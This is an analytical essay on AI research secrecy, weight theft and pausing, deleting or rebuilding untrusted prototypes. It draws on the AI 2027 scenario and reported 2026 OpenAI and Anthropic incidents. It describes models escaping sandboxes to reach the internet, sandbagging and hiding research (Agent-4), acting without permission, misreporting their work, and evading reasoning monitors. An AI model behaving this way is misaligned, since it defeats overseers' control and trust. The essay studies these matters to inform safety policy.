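MIRI had nothing to sell, so its secrecy is easier to interpret. Its *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI's researchers wanted clear concepts for describing alignment, but they couldn't tell in advance what else those concepts might be useful for. The update explains the problem with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, which makes a calculation more reliable but never faster. If a theory of alignment were like that, MIRI would want to spread it as widely as possible. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without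 thinking much about it. A theory of alignment like probability theory might help careless developers build more powerful systems.

MIRI also meant the policy to help its researchers think. They reported avoiding whole areas of thought because an idea might turn out to be dangerous, and thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with a colleague first and decide later whether to publish it. MIRI also considered much of its early work too confused to be useful to anyone else.

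MIRI expected closed research to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth funding. It still expected research to go faster overall.

*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* recalls that in December 2020 MIRI's leaders wrote that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Secrecy may have had nothing to do with this, since the problem was very hard and more open groups hadn't solved it either. But outsiders can't judge whether more criticism would have helped, because they never saw most of the work. In 2023 MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and communications, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and had found the public more receptive than expected.

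*Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes Anthropic's middle course. The company publishes safety research but generally does not publish research on making AI more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. Some research fits both categories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model to behave as they want, makes a model safer and easier to sell. Anthropic counts it as safety research and acknowledges that others dispute this.

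Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had begun to deploy the model by March 2023, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei has said that the company delayed release because it had doubts about safety and was reluctant to start a race. The timing fits the second reason better, since a dangerous model doesn't become safe when competitors catch up. OpenAI set off the race anyway with ChatGPT in November 2022, but Anthropic could not have known this in advance, and withholding a marketable product for months was a costly way to act on its stated beliefs.

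Some people who followed Anthropic understood its policy as a promise never to release anything better than the public state of the art. Its later frontier models did not fit that reading. A company that wants credit for restraint should probably state in writing how long the restraint will last.

### What openness is good for

The debate over OpenAI led Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, to examine openness more systematically. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* concludes that openness looks good in the short term, because ideas and code cost almost nothing to copy and publishing them lets more people use them. The effect is less certain over a somewhat longer period. A law that forced companies to share everything might reduce their spending on research, but a single developer that chose to share more would probably speed up progress.

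Bostrom's main concern is the period just before someone builds superintelligent AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and the race becomes closer. If the leader needs six months to finish and test its controls after the rest of the system works, it could lose a close race by taking that time. It could also lose by adopting a safety measure that makes the system much slower, even for a short time. As in the race model, a shorter lead leaves less room for precautions.

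Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom takes this seriously but doubts the argument that many AIs would keep each other in check. Developers who share code may build similar systems with the same flaw, so that all of them fail together. Even a stable balance among AIs might not serve human interests. He compares this to the rivalry among modern humans, which did little for the other human species that once lived alongside them.

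Bostrom's answer also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the medical benefits of advanced AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction than about getting those benefits a few years earlier.

Bostrom considers openness separately for different kinds of information, and his answers differ a great deal between them. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) also discusses which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed.

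| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Good, if it doesn't reveal too much else |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and reduces the pressure to cut corners |
| Current capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Scientific methods and source code | Good in the near term, but likely to tighten the race near the end |

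Safety research may benefit especially from outsiders, because developers can more easily fool themselves about safety than about capability. They can tell that a model is weak when it fails their tests, but an unsafe model may appear to work until it causes harm.

Bostrom considered Sutskever's plan of starting open and closing later. He thought early openness would do little damage, because methods published long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. But he objected that if a developer can close whenever it likes, its present openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. Sutskever's distinction between sharing the science and sharing the benefits doesn't solve this problem, because outsiders can check whether a company publishes its methods today but have to take its word about future benefits.

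### Whom publication helps

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that by sharing its results, OpenAI makes it easier to create more close competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues similarly argue that risk depends on the least careful group. Even if 90% of developers are cautious, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy a dangerous model, so publishing to everyone helps them disproportionately. Wasil and colleagues suspect that this happened with DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed developers how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data.

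In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the public should oppose secret, large-scale AI projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need a lot of computing power. If he was right, Alexander's careless Dr. Amoral couldn't do much with a copy downloaded at home. The owners of a large data centre could, though, and some of them may be careless too.

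Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offered a more precise test in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether attackers would have got the information anyway, whether attackers or defenders are better able to use it, and whether defenders can turn it into a fix that reaches the people at risk. Computer security researchers often publish software flaws because a company can write a patch and users can install it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers could not assume the same balance. If a paper shows how to imitate someone's voice, for example, nobody can issue a patch that stops people from believing a faked phone call.

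For a model that finds software flaws, the case for secrecy depends on what the developer would publish. The flaws can be patched, so disclosing them after a patch is widely installed mostly helps defenders. Publishing the training method would let attackers keep finding new flaws, and no patch could remove that ability.

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued that sharing information about what language models can and can't do reduces risk overall, even if it attracts more investment. Governments and the public can't prepare for abilities they don't know about. He was also less worried than others about speeding up agents built from language models, because people can read the steps such an agent writes down, which makes it safer than a larger model that does the same work internally. If developers neglect agents now, someone could later combine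 the neglected techniques with a much stronger model and produce a sudden jump in capability.

Christiano's argument is strongest where the written steps accurately reflect how the system works. It also applies much more to capabilities than to code or training methods, so it conflicts less with Yudkowsky's position than it first appears. A developer could publish its test results and keep its methods secret, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4. Rivals would still learn from the results what is possible, but governments would also learn it in time to act. That trade seems reasonable when several rivals are already close, but it is worse for a developer with a long lead and a discovery that nobody else expects.

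Wasil and colleagues recommend that a review board assess dangerous findings before release, and that researchers store withheld results in private, time-stamped archives. Researchers could later use these archives to prove they were first, which would remove one motive for publishing early, but the archives would not help a graduate student who needs a publication this year. Secrecy can also hide danger from people who might stop it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved from favouring secrecy to opposing it.

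### What nuclear secrecy achieved

Physicists faced a similar decision in 1939. Shortly after the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard realised that a splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others, and that such a chain reaction might make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in the United States and France to withhold their measurements from the journals. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results in March and April, and the Americans then published theirs. Within days of the April paper, German physicists wrote to their government about the uses of uranium.

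Szilard had more success the following year, when American physicists agreed to hold back sensitive papers. One of these contained Fermi's finding that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured less pure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Withholding Fermi's result may have slowed the German programme, though historians disagree about how much difference it made, since Germany also put far less money into the project.

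Ceasing to publish can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A frontier developer that suddenly stops publishing on a promising subject could alert its competitors in the same way.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, used guards, censorship and strict limits on what each worker could know, but spies still got in. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb's design, gave the design to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design, but they tested the copy first because they knew it would work. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a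 year or two. It still needed four years after the first American test, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium.

The comparison with AI holds best for methods. Szilard's first attempt failed because one capable group refused to join, and any agreement among AI developers to withhold research could fail for the same reason. Fuchs, like Linwei Ding at Google, already had access to what he took. The Soviet choice also shows that even a rival with good scientists may prefer to copy a proven design, so a company's ability to do original research does not rule out copying.

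The comparison is weaker on politics. The American government ran the bomb project in wartime, could censor the press and did not need customers. An AI developer needs revenue to pay for its next model, and usually gets it by letting millions of people use the current one. Alexander found the nuclear case partly reassuring, because the United States mostly failed to exploit its few years of monopoly and the bomb's later spread to other countries had not led to disaster. But governments can keep nuclear weapons in storage, whereas Yudkowsky fears a system that could cause a catastrophe the first time someone runs it without safeguards.

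The comparison with the atomic bomb fails most clearly for stolen weights. The Soviet Union had the American bomb design by 1945 but still had to build an industry to produce plutonium before it could use the design. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium in AI, but companies sell them, and a thief who already has enough of them could run a stolen model the same day.

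## Shutting a prototype down and building a more controllable one

Secrecy gives a developer time, but the developer still has to decide what to do with the prototype in the meantime. If Yudkowsky is right that a project would spend at least a year with a powerful system it cannot align, running that system would be dangerous even if no outsider knew. The developer can stop, which can mean several different things.

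| Decision | What the developer keeps | What a thief could still take |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running the model but store its weights | The complete model, as evidence and as a fallback | The complete model |
| Delete the weights | Its methods, data and records | The methods, and any copy the developer forgot |
| Return to an earlier version | A weaker model that it knows better | The earlier version, and the prototype if it is still in storage |
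| Train the same model further | The same model, with its faults reduced or better hidden | The model at every stage of the repair |
| Build a successor by a more transparent method | A new model whose reasoning people can follow | The successor, and the prototype if it is still in storage |

A developer can combine these options, for example by storing the prototype, going back to an earlier version for daily work, and using that version to help build the successor.

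Further training usually takes the least effort because it starts from a model that already works, but it is easy to get wrong. If a developer trains a model against every false report the developer notices, the model may become honest, or it may go on misreporting what it has done in ways nobody notices. The test results could look the same in both cases. A more transparent method takes longer but makes it easier to tell which has happened.

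### A thief and a rival during the rebuild

Fear of copying gives a developer reason to rebuild quickly or not at all. The longer the prototype sits in storage, the more chances a thief has to take it, and rivals continue to work on their own versions in the meantime.

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the stored weights in any month and the rebuild takes six months. The chance that someone copies the prototype before the successor is ready is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. If the rebuild takes a year, the chance rises to 46%. If the rebuild takes six months but better security cuts the monthly chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to 6%.

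Deletion removes this risk, provided that the developer finds every copy and that nobody has stolen one already. But it probably also slows the rebuild, because the researchers lose the model they were studying. Let *p* be the monthly chance of theft and *r* the monthly chance that a rival builds an equivalent model independently. If the developer keeps the weights and rebuilds in six months, the chance that someone else has the capability first is

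*1 − ((1 − p) × (1 − r))^6*.

If it deletes them and needs nine months, the chance is *1 − (1 − r)^9*.

| Monthly chance of theft | Monthly chance that a rival catches up | Keep the weights, rebuild in 6 months | Delete them, rebuild in 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 42% | 31% |
| 5% | 8% | 55% | 53% |
| 5% | 15% | 72% | 77% |
| 1% | 8% | 43% | 53% |

Roughly, the developer should keep the weights if *r* times the months deletion would add is larger than *p* times the months the file would spend in storage. The developer therefore has more reason to keep the prototype if a rival is faster, and more reason to delete it if security is weaker. If *r* is 15% a month, the average lead is about seven months, which is within the range researchers measured in 2026. At that rate, someone else will probably get there first whether or not the developer keeps the file.

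The table treats a theft and a rival's success as equally bad, which may be wrong. A rival's model might have reasonable safeguards, while a stolen prototype still has the fault that made its developer shut it down. A developer that considers theft much worse should delete the prototype sooner than the table suggests.

The chance of theft also depends on whether the developer keeps the model running. A running model sits on many servers that employees and software have to reach, while a stored one can be kept encrypted on a few disconnected drives in a guarded room. Shutting a prototype down should therefore make it considerably harder to steal, which is a reason for keeping the stored copy, at least for a while.

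Deletion also has less obvious drawbacks. If a thief already has a copy, the developer needs its own copy to find out what the stolen model can do and to test defences against it. If researchers later disagree about whether the prototype was dangerous, nobody can repeat the tests.

Deleting a prototype's weights may cost its developer less money than it seems. Final training runs use only a small share of research computing, so a developer that keeps its methods can train the model again for a fraction of what it originally spent.

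### What developers have promised in writing

Anthropic made the clearest promise to delete a model. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, it would first try interim measures if a model crossed a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. If those measures were inadequate, it would take a deployed model offline and replace it with a weaker one, and where the problem was security, it would "delete model weights." The company expected to need such steps rarely. Anthropic itself judged whether the interim measures were adequate, so deletion depended on its willingness to declare its own security inadequate.

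In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the if-then structure in which deletion was the last step, so there is probably no longer a fixed point at which the policy would force the company to delete a model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* notes that Anthropic also softened its earlier agreement to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Fear of rivals thus weakened the promise to stop. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview that April while it developed later models and their safeguards, but the model's *System Card* (2026) states that the policy had not required the company to withhold it.

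In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. This would cover a prototype that its staff had used widely, so deleting that prototype would be hard to reconcile with the promise. Anthropic would have to protect the weights from theft for as long as it kept them, which could be decades. A 1% yearly chance of theft adds up to about 18% over 20 years, although the model would presumably be much less dangerous by then.

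OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised to pause work on models that lacked adequate safeguards, but not to delete them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required it to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities, the highest risk level, until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, provided for pausing deployment or development if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready.

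A promise to halt a prototype is easier to keep than a promise to delete it, because the developer can restart the prototype if the alarm turns out to be false. But halting leaves the stored file in place, so the promise is only as good as the developer's security. Deletion is also hard for outsiders to verify, because they could watch a company erase a drive but couldn't easily confirm that no other copy existed.

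### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of a shutdown and rebuild is a scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* is a month-by-month forecast that draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese one called DeepCent. In one of the two endings, OpenBrain keeps using a model it has reason to distrust, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down.

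Copying matters well before the endings divide. In 2026, Chinese intelligence considers stealing the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-1, but expects to get only one attempt before OpenBrain tightens its security. In February 2027 it instead steals Agent-2, which triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. OpenBrain has kept this model from the public. The thieves use an insider's access to take the 2.5-terabyte file in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. A monitoring system detects the theft too late. If OpenBrain had capped all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the theft would have taken about 23 days.

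The theft helps DeepCent, but not enough to put it ahead. DeepCent has about half as much computing power as OpenBrain and advances at about half the pace. By September it is two months behind.

OpenBrain now depends on Agent-4, which speeds up its algorithmic progress about fiftyfold. An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies unexpectedly get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into doing them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and AI takeover where the task gives no reason for them.

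This evidence isn't proof, but the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent model, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but worry about losing a two-month lead. Then a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government starts helping to manage the company, and a joint committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that the copies use to coordinate, so that they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who quintuple its alignment expertise. The team takes frozen versions of Agent-4 from one and two weeks earlier, isolates them and asks each the same questions about its past research. The versions contradict each other. The team works out that Agent-4 had mostly solved how to understand the inner workings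 of AI models, and had hidden its results so that it could make the next model serve Agent-4's own goals. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models.

If OpenBrain had deleted Agent-4 at the first suspicion, it would have lost this evidence. The committee might then have spent months arguing about whether the company had destroyed its best model over a false alarm, while DeepCent was catching up.

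The first successor, Safer-1, reasons in English, and OpenBrain avoids training its reasoning to look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By January 2028 the team has tried many training methods on Safer-1, read its reasoning to see what each one did, and used what it learned to build Safer-2, which is readable and aligned. Safer-3 follows in February with a more advanced design that only Safer-2 can still understand. Safer-4, in April, is far more capable than the best humans in every field. AIs have written most of the case for its safety, and some researchers beg for more time, but they are refused because DeepCent is too close behind.

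### What has to go right

OpenBrain's rebuild works because several things go right.

- The researchers catch Agent-4 before it has built its own replacement. A model that was slightly better at hiding would have left them with nothing to show the committee.
- Agent-4 does not prevent its own shutdown, even though it runs much of the company, including its cybersecurity.
- The transparent model is still fast. Safer-1's factor of 20 is twice what DeepCent had in August. If transparency had cut it to 5, OpenBrain would have fallen behind almost immediately.
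- The government provides more computing power. It effectively closes the projects of the five next-largest American developers and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has about 10%.
- Nobody steals anything important during the rebuild. By December, OpenBrain has security between RAND's SL4 and SL5.
- The alignment problem turns out to be solvable within about three months, with a lot of help from AI.

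Agent-4's failure to resist is easy to doubt, since a system so capable might persuade the committee, discredit the safety team or copy itself elsewhere before anyone voted. Agent-4 may be much better at AI research than at office politics, and the committee may lock the memory before Agent-4 learns of the decision, but a developer would be unwise to rely on this. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant of the scenario, changes the assumption about shutting Agent-4 down and gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind.

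The extra computing power may matter even more. The rebuild uses up OpenBrain's entire lead, and by December DeepCent's models are about as capable. OpenBrain regains the lead mainly because it has five times as many chips, which it has only because the government took them from other companies. Few real developers could count on such help, and without it, a company in OpenBrain's position would have a safer model but no way to stop a less careful rival from overtaking it.

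Kokotajlo and colleagues call their technical assumptions optimistic and say that the slowdown ending is not a plan they recommend. Even in this ending, the shutdown fixes only one of the two leading projects. DeepCent learns about Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault, but slowing down would put it further behind, so it picks a quick remedy that doesn't work. China's misaligned AI betrays it, and the two countries' AIs strike a bargain that avoids war.

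### The case for a short pause once the system exists

Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a reason to pause at this late stage rather than earlier. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he considers mainly the interests of people alive today. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

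The argument is that safety researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system, because until it exists they have to guess which problems it will have. Once it exists, early safety work removes a lot of risk and later work removes less, while people keep dying of things the system might cure.

A simple calculation, which is not Bostrom's, shows how this can favour a limited pause over none or a very long one. Suppose that deploying a system today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, that research halves this risk every two months, and that a successful deployment would prevent almost all deaths. About 0.06% of the world's population dies each month, so waiting another month is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.06 percentage points, which it does for about 13 months. If the risk took 30 years to halve, waiting would not be worthwhile at all.

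This calculation assumes that nobody else can deploy the system first. With the 5% monthly chance of theft from the earlier example, the chance of theft during a 13-month pause would be about 50%. A developer with weak security or a close rival would have to end the pause much sooner, and would get less safety from it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

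His argument supports keeping the weights. The main benefit of pausing late is that researchers can study the system, and they cannot do that once the developer has deleted it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its models several times in 2026, for different reasons and with different results.

| What OpenAI stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|
| Internal use of a research model built for very long tasks (before July) | More training and monitoring, then limited use again |
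| Trial-and-error training of models meant for release (summer) | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned training run of this kind | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (September) | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Training of the model that caused the September pause | OpenAI abandoned it |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

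The model for long tasks had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and a limited group of employees was using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept trying when it met obstacles that would have made earlier models give up. In one test, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to post its results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on the company's internal chat.

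OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI then restored limited access to the same model, and the repair appears to have worked for the faults it knew about.

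The incident also spread one of OpenAI's methods. The model had posted a new technique for training small language models faster. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and a series of later record-setting entries in the same public competition credited it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. The technique was minor, but a developer that keeps a prototype running for research should consider the model itself a possible source of leaks, along with thieves and careless employees.

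The two-week summer pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might have Critical cyber capabilities. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had used the pause to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Under the new requirements, monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. A significant number of Astra workloads remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

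OpenAI introduced these measures to contain its own models, and did not mention rivals or copying in that announcement. Some of the measures would also help against theft, because a network that stops a model from sending data out makes it harder for an intruder to send out the weights.

On 20 September, a research model in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI stopped the run only about two and a half hours later. The company then paused the training and testing of all its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the review,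 OpenAI's AI agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models limited internet access. OpenAI responded by training its frontier models without live internet access.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model responsible, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. Of these cases, this is the closest to giving up a prototype. OpenAI may still have the weights, since ending a model's training doesn't require deleting them. The model was also unfinished and used for research, so giving it up was a much smaller loss than giving up a product.

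These pauses were short compared with the six-month rebuild in the illustration. With a 5% monthly chance of theft, a two-week pause adds a risk of about 2.5% and uses up only a small part of a lead of several months. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but neither was stopping. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, told Axios that keeping people in charge would take more than a temporary pause by one company. He is probably right about the larger race, but a company can still use a two-week pause to fix a specific hole in its network.

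### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it announced it would hold the new version back. According to Mint, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. The model that had reached the internet a week earlier was a different one.

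The faults were partly side effects of making the model less "lazy", or less likely to give up when the work gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and keeping a model within its authorised task. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A developer that trains the same model further has to keep it within its task without making it lazy again, which is one reason a repair can take longer than expected.

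OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public but may not have shut it down. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. If it did, the weights stayed on working servers, where they were easier to steal than in storage.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), only days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The delay does not seem to have weakened OpenAI's competitive position. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also charged 20% less per token for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra.

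It's harder to tell whether the faults are gone. The main comparisons in OpenAI's system card, as Mowshowitz quotes them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, are with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding 6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may report on its work much better than 6.1 did, but still worse than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

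GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. When OpenBrain rebuilt its model in *AI 2027*, it accepted a less capable one so that it could read the model's thoughts. OpenAI instead released a more capable model that is somewhat harder to read. It added protection by expanding its monitoring, strengthening the containment of internal training and testing, and limiting the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller group of approved users.

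OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that month, describes the general process. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. During research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. The process should make it easier to stop a model like GPT-6.1 Astra at an early stage, though OpenAI still decides the outcome of most reviews itself.

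Developers may also now be able to build new versions quickly. A LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, assumed that OpenAI could largely train GPT-6.1 within a week, and concluded that short pauses would not mean very much. If that is right, a developer can scrap a bad version and try again with little delay, but a rival with similar methods and a stolen or distilled starting point could presumably work at a similar speed.

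OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour and did not mention copying as a reason, though it did cite copying as a reason for the safeguards on the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI gave much the same warning as Anthropic about copies without safeguards. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, 54.0% of the time and that of GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time.

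If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October with safeguards like those of GPT-6 Astra, copiers could probably have recovered much of its reasoning. Withholding it therefore made distillation harder, whether or not OpenAI intended this. But the benefit was limited because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. Unless OpenAI improved GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before November, copiers had about two months to extract that model's reasoning.

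## Giving a prototype only to selected users

A developer can let a few outsiders use a prototype instead of shutting it down or releasing it to everyone. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, and Anthropic did it on a much larger scale in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Both companies expected others to build something similar before long, so the value of delaying a wider release depended on what people did in the meantime.

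### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. OpenAI published a paper and a 124-million-parameter version but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

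OpenAI didn't think this would prevent copying. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

| 2019 | Parameters released | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Some outside researchers could reproduce the full model |
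| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model like this one |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had found minimal evidence of misuse |

Four research organisations studied the larger models during the delay, and some early findings were worrying. In Cornell University research that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI thought a practical detector of machine-written text would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and existing detectors reached only the low to mid-90s. The nine months therefore did little to make GPT-2 itself safer. OpenAI released the full model because it had seen useful applications and hardly any misuse, and because it knew others could build a similar model anyway.

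*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored online forums for signs that people were misusing its model. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but they showed little technical understanding, and nobody seemed to be carrying out a serious plan. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion to press coverage of the model's announcement. Announcing a model while withholding it can therefore draw attention to how it could be misused, though in this case the people discussing misuse couldn't do much about it. Skilled criminals and governments could have misused the model without OpenAI noticing.

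Outsiders who copied GPT-2 disagreed about whether to publish. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to release a replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released theirs (*OpenGPT-2*) while OpenAI was still holding back the largest model, partly to show that it could be done. They also had to build a substitute for OpenAI's dataset, and four years later people were still downloading the substitute almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

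Later opinions of the delay were mixed. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought it was not very useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but saw some value in the precedent. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's later explanation that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it expected dangerous AI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, objected that the release was an early example of the gradual approach OpenAI now favoured. The record supports Brundage, since OpenAI studied each size before it released the next. But nobody can say how much harm the delay prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened after an immediate release.

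A staged release also depends on the weights staying secret between stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later.

### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more concrete evidence of danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It had not specifically trained the model to hack. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the model's hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

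In their test, they put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and check its guesses. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

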